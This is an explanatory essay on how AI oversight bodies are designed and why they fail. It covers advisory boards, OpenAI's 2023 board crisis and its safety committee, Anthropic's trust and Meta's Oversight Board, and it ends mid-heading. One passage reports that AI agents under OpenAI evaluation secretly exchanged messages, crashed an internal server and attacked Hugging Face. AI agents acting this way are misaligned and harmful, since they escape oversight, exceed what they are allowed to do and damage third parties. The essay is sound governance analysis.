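By April 2019, almost a year into the work, New York City had not identified a single system to its task force, according to two members in the *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019). They had helped develop a form for agencies to describe their systems, but the city had the task force abandon it for reasons that the two members said were unclear. The day before the hearing, the city suggested that it might eventually provide two examples. Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the council to give members a legal right to request information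 if the city kept refusing. Haven and Selbst (2019), in *Open Algorithms Law*, also called for access to details of particular systems.

The city cited privacy and security. It also faced a practical difficulty because the law's definition was broad enough to include a sum in a spreadsheet. Some members wanted to keep it broad so that it covered everything important, while others feared that this would make any rule unworkable. They never agreed on a replacement.

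The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force eventually reviewed four systems, one each from the transport, police, education and fire departments. According to the task force (2019), reaching consensus sometimes meant choosing general recommendations over more specific ones. Some members wanted a new city office with enforcement powers, but others objected, so the recommendations covered only the functions everyone could agree on. As at the World Trade Organization, people who preferred existing practice could preserve it just by withholding their consent.

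New York City's task force published its report in November 2019 and dissolved as the law required, so it didn't formally collapse. It had gathered more than 400 recommendations from members, experts and the public, and its chairs praised its careful deliberation. But WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* quotes Meredith Whittaker, one of the outside members, as saying that the report "could have been written without a task force convened". Mayor Bill de Blasio then created the post of algorithms officer within his own administration.

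### The weaker side left the facial recognition talks

In February 2014 the US Commerce Department began talks on a voluntary code for companies that use facial recognition. The talks were open to anyone, and technology companies, their trade associations, and consumer and privacy groups took part.

The talks broke down over consent. The consumer groups wanted companies to get a person's permission before using facial recognition to identify a stranger on a public street. Industry representatives would not accept this even as a minimum, and in June 2015 nine groups walked out together. The department continued without them, and a year later the remaining participants finished voluntary guidelines that didn't require such permission.

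No federal law required consent, so companies could carry on as before if the talks failed. The industry therefore had little need to keep the groups involved. By leaving, the groups withheld their endorsement of the guidelines, but the talks also lost the people most likely to object to the text.

### A new government closed the Homeland Security board

The US Department of Homeland Security announced its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. Its 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, along with civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. They were to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

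In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework developed with the board's help. Two months later the Trump administration took office and ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, saying that it wanted to stop misusing resources and concentrate on national security. The board's members had plenty to disagree about, but no public quarrel ended it. Its own conduct probably had little to do with the decision, which also applied to committees with no connection to AI.

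The closure affected some members more than others. The chief executive of a large AI company has other ways to reach the government, while a civil rights group may have few.

### Why resignation works once

These advisers faced a choice that the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. An adviser who leaves can usually damage only the organisation's reputation, while a customer who leaves takes money away from it.

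Suppose the seven-seat panel could only advise, and the developer would gain 10 units by ignoring it and releasing a model early. The bad publicity from each resignation would do the developer 3 units of harm. If only the computer scientist threatens to leave, the developer does better to release early. If it expects four members to leave together, the harm would total 12 units, and it does better to wait.

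The threat to resign is most useful before anyone carries it out. Once the four have resigned, the developer has already suffered the bad publicity, and they can't resign again over its next model. The developer can also replace them with people who seem less likely to leave. Resigning can still achieve something after the threat has failed, since Axon halted its drone after the resignations. But the former members could no longer threaten to resign when the company returned to facial recognition.

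Valuable access can also make a threat to resign less believable. Members of Axon's board had unusual access to products still in development, which they lost by resigning. Non-disclosure agreements also limited what they could say afterwards, so their report on the drone could draw only on product details that Axon had already made public.

Hirschman warned that the people who care most about quality may leave first, so the group loses its strongest critics. The facial recognition talks fit this pattern. But staying can also weaken dissent. Hirschman noted, in writing about American officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the government, that colleagues can get used to a regular dissenter and discount whatever that person says. The campaign group on the seven-seat panel could face the same problem if it objected to every release and never left.

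### Divergent interests or a lack of power?

None of the five bodies could compel its sponsor to do anything, so they may have failed for that reason rather than because their members wanted different things. To compare the two explanations, we can ask whether each body would have survived if its members had wanted the same things, and whether it would have survived if it had held binding power. The answers below are judgements, since we can't rerun the cases.

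| Body | If members had shared the same goals | If it had held binding power |
|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Might have survived, if staff accepted every member | Staff would have had even more reason to fight over seats |
| Axon's board | Would still have faced a company that ignored it | Could have stopped the announcement |
| New York task force | Would still have lacked information | Could have demanded the information |
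| Facial recognition talks | Would probably have reached a code | Might have reached one, if failure had also hurt industry |
| Homeland Security board | Would still have closed | Would have needed a law protecting it from closure |

Differing interests among the members best explain the collapse of the facial recognition talks. They also contributed to the failure in New York, where some of the officials worked for the agencies under review. At Axon the main conflict was between the board and the company, and at Google it was between the company and its staff.

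A lack of power can't explain everything either, because Axon's board was just as powerless during the years when the company took much of its advice. But in 2022, Axon wanted something badly enough to break its promise. A conflict of interest therefore helps explain when a body gets into trouble, and the body then can't recover partly because it lacks power.

Google's council also lacked legitimacy, which is a separate problem. Many employees objected to James judging technology that affects gay and transgender people. Giving her a binding vote would have strengthened that objection.

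These five cases are well known partly because they went badly. Other advisory bodies with no power and divided members may have carried on without attracting attention, so the cases can't show how often such bodies fail.

### Repair them or do without them?

After Google closed its council, MIT Technology Review asked a dozen experts what should happen next for its article *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Several wanted a better council. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said companies should publish how they choose members and give boards real authority. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a board that could refuse projects. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme, doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that change quickly.

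They didn't all want the same members. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, complained that the council had only one philosopher and called for more professional ethicists. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted Google to pay affected communities to review its products. Gregory would have excluded anyone with a record of discrimination. A company that followed all this advice would still have to decide whose record counts as discriminatory, and much of the argument over James was about that question.

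Others rejected such councils altogether. The technology writer Adam Greenfield called the council a "fig leaf" and couldn't imagine any advisory panel blocking what the market demands. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University wanted to empower the companies' opponents rather than invite them into friendly partnerships. Os Keyes, then a doctoral student, had no advice for Google and urged people to organise and press their representatives for regulation.

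Axon's experience supports part of each argument. The board did change products, so Greenfield's view is too sweeping. But Axon later returned to facial recognition, which suggests that a company follows a board's advice only as long as it wants to. Ryan Calo, one of the members who resigned, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". His position allows for advisory boards as long as they don't replace regulation.

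More authority would have helped Axon's board, although OpenAI's 2023 board crisis shows that formal power isn't always enough. New York's task force had a narrower need, for guaranteed access to information.

### Early warning signs

Several problems were visible before these bodies failed:

- The sponsor announces the members without explaining how it chose them. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity group Project Include, also criticised Google for not telling the members who their colleagues would be.
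- Members keep asking for basic information and get hypothetical examples or promises. In New York this went on for months before two of them complained in public.
- The body can't agree on what it is supposed to review. A former participant in the New York task force said in testimony published by BetaNYC that members still had no agreed definition after nearly a year.
- Officials or managers drop a working method without giving members a reason, as happened with New York's forms.
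- The sponsor prepares an announcement before the advice is ready, or applies a proposal to a use that the members never examined.
- One side would be happy for the talks to fail. The facial recognition talks had this weakness from the first day.
- A single executive or minister can end the body without anyone else's agreement.

The first and last of these signs are visible when a sponsor announces a body, while candidates can still refuse a seat or ask for better terms. The others may appear only after members have let the sponsor use their names.

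Rejected advice is a less reliable sign of collapse. Axon rejected some of its board's recommendations before 2022, but the members stayed because it accepted others. An adviser who resigned over the first refusal would have missed the chance to influence later products. It is more worrying when a sponsor stops waiting for advice, because members then can't affect the decision even when they agree with each other.

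## What happens when an AI company's overseers have binding power?

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, unlike Axon's ethics board, could dismiss the chief executive, and no shareholder could overrule it. The board dismissed him on a Friday and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday night.

A charity controlled OpenAI at the time. The charity's directors had a duty to pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. They had no duty to make money for investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

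### Four votes out of six

Three of the six directors worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Dismissing Altman took four votes, which came from Sutskever and the three outsiders. If any one of them had sided with Altman, the board would have split 3–3 and he would have kept his job.

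The four had only recently become a majority. The board started 2023 with nine members, and three left during the year, leaving six. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering replacing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

The narrow margin helps explain why the four acted in secret. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman and sent it only to the three outsiders, as a disappearing email. He testified that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear if he had known about them.

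Secrecy protected the majority but made the evidence harder to check. Most of the memo's screenshots came from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and Sutskever didn't speak to several of the colleagues he named in it. He alleged in one part that Altman had lied about a colleague's view of the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Sutskever later admitted that he didn't know whether the model in question had gone through that board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

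### Reasons and interests

Toner gave her reasons in video testimony for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded and accused of betraying its mission. According to Fortune (2026), she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. If she was right, the board had a strong reason to act, because directors can't supervise a chief executive who misinforms them.

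Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Murati to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Musk lost the case (Arroyo, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*, 2026). But the case was about Musk's claims, so his defeat doesn't show whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

People have also suggested private motives for the four votes. Sutskever had a financial reason to keep Altman, because a failed dismissal could have made his OpenAI shares worthless, but he testified that he wasn't worried about losing them. By the time of the trial he was one of OpenAI's largest known individual shareholders, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He may also have had a career motive to remove Altman, whom he accused in his memo of setting another senior researcher against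 him.

OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's links to Anthropic, a competitor. Toner had been associated with a charitable funder whose former head is married to Anthropic's president. A month before the vote, she published an article that Sutskever remembered as critical of OpenAI and favourable to Anthropic. Sutskever had at one point supported asking her to leave the board, so she may also have had a reason to act first. D'Angelo's company sold access to chatbots and could have competed with some of OpenAI's products.

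None of this proves that a private interest decided a vote. A director who sincerely thought Altman was dishonest would have voted the same way, and OpenAI's lawyer had good reason to make the board look bad.

### The board gives in

Sutskever hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. Within days, more than 700 of about 770, including Sutskever himself, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, which made the threat believable.

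Many employees had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Others may have liked working for Altman, or resented how little the board told them. Investors also pressed for his return.

The directors looked for alternatives. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it and recalled that Toner was the most supportive. He couldn't say which company had approached the other. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

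According to Sutskever, executives told the board that losing Altman would destroy the company, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with it. Her answer is easier to defend than it sounds, because the charity existed to benefit humanity, and closing a dangerous company might do that. But most of the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the charity had no authority.

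On Tuesday night the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The two new directors were Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

They hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders, and without letting Altman respond.

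The old board's defenders can say that it acted on its own judgement against the wishes of a powerful chief executive, as an independent board should. Its critics can agree and still fault it for using its greatest power without a plan to keep the staff. Consulting more people might have produced such a plan, but any leak could have cost the four members their majority.

### A committee that can halt a release

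OpenAI (2024) announced its next safety body, the Safety and Security Committee, in May 2024, with Taylor as chair and Altman, D'Angelo and the lawyer Nicole Seligman as members. By September, Altman and Taylor were no longer on the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone, The Decoder reported.

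In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also has a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the committee's position:

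- It belongs to the charity's board, and its chair can't sit on the company's board.
- The company must give it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
- It keeps its power to require safety measures, up to halting a release.
- On safety and security, its members and the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.

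This wording leaves it unclear whether a release can go ahead if the committee says nothing. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that would settle the question, or its definition of "safety and security".

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, points to the overlap between the two boards as another weakness. In early September Kolter was the only member of the charity's board who didn't also sit on the company's. The others had to weigh shareholders' interests in ordinary business decisions but ignore them in decisions about safety. The agreement requires annual training on these duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps deliver.

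That month the charity appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the charity's board and the committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. If the committee's membership hasn't otherwise changed, it has five members, three of whom sit on both boards. If it decides by simple majority, those three could outvote Kolter and Christiano.

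Christiano's appointment may also meet a deadline. The Delaware Department of Justice required at least two directors, including Kolter, to serve only on the charity's board within a year. California's version requires one "current" director in addition to Kolter, so a new director might not count under a strict reading.

Christiano's roles illustrate how hard it is to find experts without ties. He has a past tie to OpenAI and was once a trustee of Anthropic's trust. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He has criticised the industry publicly too. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, says he doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

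### The committee's record in 2026

The clearest evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony and adds that he described no pushback from the company. Kolter didn't say which models he meant or how long the delays lasted.

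The break-in at Hugging Face that July was a harder test, because it involved models that OpenAI was still evaluating. A power to halt releases doesn't help much if a model can do damage before release. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within a week.

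It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. After the attack, OpenAI (2026) said the committee would oversee the company's review of the incident.

OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains these pauses and the company's conclusion that its Astra model was safe enough to release, but doesn't mention the committee. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, which covers the company's decision in September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, doesn't mention it either. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation.

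The committee may have ordered these decisions, approved them, or heard about them later. Managers could also have stopped the release because they expected the committee to block it, in which case the committee's power would have affected the decision without a vote. Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's announcements which of these happened. A short public note whenever the committee considers a major release would fix that without revealing technical secrets.

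If the charity and the company disagree about what staff and services the charity reasonably needs, the California agreement lets the charity's board decide. But Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the charity a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

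Supporters of the committee can point to real written powers and two formal requests for delay. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the new structure contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the company's original proposal. The main objection in 2026 is that most of the people who could demand more staff for the charity also run the company that would pay for them.

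### Anthropic's trust chooses the directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the company's directors but doesn't rule on models. Its power to choose directors comes from a special class of shares, called Class T, and the number of seats it fills grew in stages.

The trustees choose their own successors, so investors don't make those appointments. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they may have other interests, such as jobs elsewhere, friends in the company, or a wish to stay on good terms with it. Two of the first five trustees left early. One left to avoid conflicts with his employer's policy work, and Christiano left to take a government job.

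The trust's power is also indirect. The directors it elects have a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against the company's public purpose, and the trustees can't order them to halt a release. If the trustees objected to a release, they would have to replace directors and wait for the new ones to reverse the decision, which could take longer than the release itself.

According to Anthropic's description of the trust, most amendments would need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without it. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard for an experimental design and said the required majority would rise as the trust's powers grew. It didn't specify the size of that majority in the description.

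The size of the required majority determines who can protect the trust. If the rule required 80% of shareholders' votes, any group with more than 20% could block a change, so the founders and staff might be able to defend the trust alone. If the rule required only 60%, they and any allies would need more than 40%.

Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing in 2026 make these details more important. Public shareholders are numerous and hard to organise, which could make a supermajority less likely. But they may care less about the mission than early investors who accepted the trust when they invested. American companies must describe the rights attached to their shares when they list, so a listing should at least let outsiders examine the rules.

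The trust's advantage over OpenAI's 2023 board is that it can influence the company without a crisis. By choosing directors who take safety seriously, it may prevent conflicts that would otherwise require it to dismiss someone. Its critics answer that nobody knows how it would behave in a serious dispute. Its best-known public acts are appointments, such as that of Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, and it has not yet faced a public crisis like OpenAI's.

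### Meta's board rules on posts and advises on policy

Meta's Oversight Board has a narrower binding power, which it uses regularly. Users and the company can refer posts to it, and Meta has promised to carry out each ruling unless doing so could break the law. When the board recommends a policy change, Meta only has to consider it and reply publicly.

A 2023 case involving Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, shows how differently Meta treats its Oversight Board's orders and recommendations. Hun Sen had threatened his opponents with violence in a video. Meta removed the video, as the board ordered. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but Meta declined and so kept control of its relationship with his government.

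Meta pays for the board through an independent trust, which it set up with $130 million in 2019 and gave another $150 million in 2022. The trustees manage the money and can remove members for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decide cases. Meta therefore can't punish a ruling by withholding next month's salaries. But the trust will eventually need more money, and Meta has no obligation to fund it indefinitely, so the board has a reason to worry about Meta's goodwill in the long run.

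The board has a better record than most bodies in the previous section. Meta has generally carried out the board's rulings on posts. In December 2025 the board said Meta had also acted on about three-quarters of its more than 300 recommendations. That figure counts a small change of wording the same as a major reform, and the board probably avoids recommending what Meta would never accept.

In January 2025 Meta bypassed the board on its largest recent change, announcing that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily, but could not stop them because its binding authority covers individual posts, not the rules used to judge them.

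In January 2026 the board announced its first case about a permanent account ban, which could bring it closer to decisions that affect users' livelihoods. Its defenders value its published reasons and Meta's steady compliance with its rulings. Critics reply that it hears only dozens of cases a year out of millions of disputes, and that it gives Meta's policies a legitimacy they haven't earned. Both sides can be right, since a fair ruling on one post does little for people whose cases the board never hears.

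### What companies put in writing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have unusually elaborate structures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest overall score | 34% (Anthropic) |
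| Median overall score | 18% |
| Lowest overall score | 8% (Cohere) |
| Median score for risk governance | 20% |
| Companies with a board-level risk committee | 3 of 12 |
| Companies scoring 10% or less on that item | 9 of 12 |
| Companies scoring zero on internal audit | 7 of 12 |

The low scores for governance are harder to excuse than the rest. Nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks, but companies in other industries have had risk committees and auditors for decades. A company that adopted the best governance practice of each of its peers would score 75%. (In September 2026 six companies promised board committees under the White House Accord.)

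These percentages measure how much of a list of good practices a company has committed to in one kind of document, not how safe the company is or how likely its board would be to stop a dangerous release. A company can score well and break its promises, or have a committee that its policy never mentions. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice, that they looked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and that scoring involves judgement. They work at SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger risk management, and some of them had helped to write the framework they scored companies against.

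OpenAI's written policy lagged behind its actual oversight arrangements. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI hadn't updated its Preparedness Framework, which governs when a model is safe to release, since April 2025. The framework therefore left out the committee's place in the charity and its power to require safety measures, so anyone who scored OpenAI from that policy alone would have missed the company's most important formal check.

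In the framework, OpenAI also promised an update before any model reached the "critical" level of capability, but it placed Astra at that level without having made one.

### When staff, money or information can leave

OpenAI's 2023 board could give an order, but it couldn't make people stay and carry it out. A rough calculation shows how quickly departures weaken a formal power. Suppose the directors thought OpenAI was worth 100 to the mission under Altman and would be worth 120 under someone better. If a sixth of the 120 was lost when staff left, replacing him would achieve nothing. More than 90% of the staff threatened to go. If they had all gone and the value had fallen in proportion, the new chief executive would have had to be about eleven times as good as Altman to make up for it.

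Some of the signatories might have stayed. An employee who left alone would have given up a good job without changing anything, so each person's threat depended on the others. Microsoft reduced that risk by offering them all jobs. A future board could weaken the same threat by preparing a successor whom staff trust and explaining its reasons on the first day.

A veto over a release is harder for staff to undo than the dismissal of a chief executive. If OpenAI's committee halts a model and half the staff resign in protest, the model is still unreleased. The staff could build another elsewhere, but that takes months and a lot of computing power. A committee that can only block releases may therefore achieve more than a board that can replace the leadership, despite the board's broader power.

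Financial pressure usually weakens overseers more slowly. Investors can refuse to fund a company whose overseers keep delaying it, and at Anthropic enough of them could rewrite the trust. Meta can let the Oversight Board's funding run down. OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the committee's rights would survive the listing. Overseers are safer if changing their powers requires the consent of people who don't gain from the change. Advance notice to a public authority also helps, and the California agreement requires it for material changes to the committee's authority.

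A committee can't halt something it hasn't heard about, even if its veto is well protected. Kolter has the right to attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive, but this doesn't help him if managers don't tell the directors about a problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages since May, and OpenAI's staff didn't understand what that meant. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company has since begun to let outside evaluators work inside it. These evaluators could give overseers a source of information that doesn't depend on management.

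## Who should sit, for how long, and under which voting rule?

The founders of an oversight committee decide who gets a seat, who can remove members and how many votes a decision needs. Careful choices can limit the damage biased members do. But every rule also gives somebody a new way to get the result they want, so founders need to consider how each one could be abused.

### Seats for interests, experts and parties

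A member who represents a constituency, like the rival developer on the seven-seat panel, brings inside knowledge but also a private interest. Independent members don't have that interest, but somebody has to choose them. If the developer under oversight picked both academics, it could keep its critics off the panel without breaking any rule on financial ties.

Founders can also appoint members who advise but don't vote, which is one of the options Schuett and colleagues list. The developer and the investor could then explain test results and challenge other people's claims while the remaining five members decide.

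US commissions often balance political parties instead. The president's party usually has a bare majority of the seats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). If a decision needs more than a bare majority, that party must win over at least one member of the other party. If a bare majority is enough, three members of a five-member commission can decide without the other two.

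There is little sign that party balance alone makes members more moderate. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews how US counter-terrorism programmes affect people's rights, must have members from different parties. Yet in 2023 it split along party lines over whether a court should approve searches of Americans' data, according to The Record's *Trump admin tells all Democrats on intelligence oversight board to resign*. Federal election commissioners have also voted in party blocs. These two cases can't settle the question, because a board drawn from one party might have taken a more extreme position with no recorded dissent. A proper test would compare similar decisions by balanced and unbalanced commissions.

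Requiring party balance can also leave seats empty. The parties' lack of cooperation delayed appointments to the privacy board under Presidents Bush and Obama, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). A cap on one party's seats also doesn't guarantee the other party any. If no more than three of five members may share a party, a board with three Republicans and two vacancies complies.

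### Three chambers for forests

The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets the standards behind a label for responsibly sourced timber, divides its members into economic, environmental and social chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, regardless of its size. Within each chamber, members from richer countries and members from poorer countries each hold half of its votes.

Suppose 600 timber companies, 300 environmental groups and 100 unions and community groups join a body of this kind. If each member had one vote, the companies would have 60% of the votes and could win any simple majority vote. If each of the three groups instead had its own chamber with equal voting weight, the companies would have a third of the vote, and signing up another 600 companies would not increase their share.

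Two united chambers can overrule the third if a motion needs two-thirds of all votes, which they can just reach, but not if it needs a majority in every chamber. The two-thirds rule is sometimes the stricter one, though. A motion with 55% support in each chamber would fall well short of two-thirds but would have the majorities it needs under the other rule.

Requiring a majority in every chamber makes deadlock more likely. The seven-seat panel could have an industry chamber (the developer, the investor and the rival), a public chamber (the security office and the campaign group) and an expert chamber (the two academics). The members in the first section wanted between 10 and 180 days of testing for a new model. If any four votes were enough to pass a proposal, repeated proposals would move the requirement to the computer scientist's 60 days.

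With chambers, the developer and the investor could block any increase once the requirement reached 20 days. The campaign group could block any reduction unless the requirement was above 180 days. The gridlock interval would so run from 20 to 180 days, almost as wide as the 10 to 180 days under unanimity. But the industry members could no longer shorten testing for every company by winning over one academic.

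Small chambers are also easier to capture. In the example with 1,000 members, anyone who controls 50 of the 100 members of the social chamber can block every motion, while blocking motions in the economic chamber would take 300 members. A body with chambers therefore has to check which chamber each member joins and who pays that member.

### The choices for an AI ethics board

*How to design an AI ethics board* covers many smaller decisions that companies can easily treat as formalities.

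| Decision | Main options | What to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Legal structure | A separate organisation, or a group of employees | A separate board can bind the company by contract and serve several companies. Employees get information more easily, but managers can disband their group |
| First members | The company's directors choose them, or a formation committee does | Bad first appointments can destroy the board, and a committee may have more time to check candidates |
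| Later members | The board chooses them, or the company does | A company that keeps this power can change the board's direction over time |
| Size | Usually 10 to 20 | Large boards can handle more cases. Small ones agree more easily, but one member's conflict of interest matters more |
| Working time | From an hour or two a week to full-time | Reviewing a risky release takes time, but few qualified people can leave their jobs |
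| Counting a majority | Out of all members, or out of those present | On a board of ten, a majority takes six votes in the first case. If seven attend, it takes four in the second |
| Meetings | On fixed dates, or when needed | A board that can call urgent meetings only at the company's request can't respond properly to an emergency |
| Override | Never, or by the company's directors | The contract could require the directors to reach the same majority as the board |

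Schuett and colleagues reason mainly from a handful of existing boards. Their list is a good guide to what founders must decide, but it doesn't show which options work best. For instance, letting board members choose their successors protects the board from the company but also lets them pick people who agree with them.

Quadratic voting lets members cast extra votes on a question they care about, usually at a rising price per vote. This could help a member with unusually strong evidence. On a divided committee, it would give just as much help to a rival who cares about the result because of a large private gain.

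### How long should members stay?

An appointer who can't dismiss members can still replace them when their terms end. Staggered terms slow this down. If the seven members of the panel serve seven years each and one seat comes up every year, a government elected for four years gets a majority of its own appointees only in its last year. With 14-year terms and a seat coming up every two years, it would appoint only two members.

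Resignations make this faster, and an appointer can also leave seats empty. A committee can guard against empty seats by letting members stay until their successors arrive. The WTO's Appellate Body might still be hearing appeals if it had had this rule. But the rule could also let an appointer who likes a member whose term has ended avoid a confirmation fight by never naming a successor.

Renewable terms give members a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice, and a committee of the board recommends who stays, so members have a reason to please their colleagues rather than Meta. A single long term removes the reason to please either, but it also keeps a poorly chosen member on the committee for longer.

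A stronger protection allows removal only for cause, meaning for reasons listed in advance. For members of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, the reasons were "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Schuett and colleagues suggest that removing a member of an ethics board should require a special majority as well as a special reason. Without the special majority, an appointer could call an unwelcome vote neglect of duty and then rule on that charge.

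### A watchdog with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) had staggered terms but no written protection from dismissal. According to PCLOB's *History and Mission*, the president appoints its full-time chair and four part-time members for six years with the Senate's consent. It needs three members for a quorum.

On 27 January 2025 President Trump dismissed all three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. One Republican seat was already empty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025), so Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only member left. Staggered terms protect a board from gradual change, but they didn't protect this one when the president ended three terms on one day.

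The board had also lacked a quorum in 2017–18 and 2021–22. Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025) reports that it can't take on new projects without one. In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board updated its rules for working without one in *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024). Williams said the new policy lets staff publish substantial reports as long as one member remains. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed Democrats, said in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that a single member still can't issue a report or guidance in the board's name.

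That distinction mattered in April 2026, when the staff published a report on Section 702. This law lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and the agencies sometimes collect Americans' messages too. The staff concluded that Section 702 remained valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance. They also warned that the FBI might miss threats if it was too hesitant to search for Americans' information. The FBI made 7,413 such searches in 2025, compared with more than 57,000 in 2023.

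Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the single-member surveillance board's report "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A board spokesperson replied that professional staff wrote it under rules adopted when the board had a quorum.

The staff may have been right about Section 702, but the board had been divided over searches under that law in 2023, and by 2026 it had no Democrat left to publish a different view. The policy was meant to keep useful work going, but it also let a one-member board influence a debate in Congress. Other committees could let staff publish facts and legal analysis without a quorum but save recommendations for a full board.

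LeBlanc and Edward Felten, another of the dismissed members, sued. A district judge ruled in their favour, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports. Six weeks later an appeals court suspended his order. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) explains that the board's statute doesn't limit the president's power to remove members, and that courts infer a limit only for bodies that decide cases. The judges also considered the loss of the quorum, but it didn't change their decision.

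The appeals court heard the case again on 17 November 2026. According to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), the members' lawyer argued that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a crucial clause from its statute. Congress could have avoided much of this argument by writing protection from firing into the law.

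### What changed with Trump v. Slaughter

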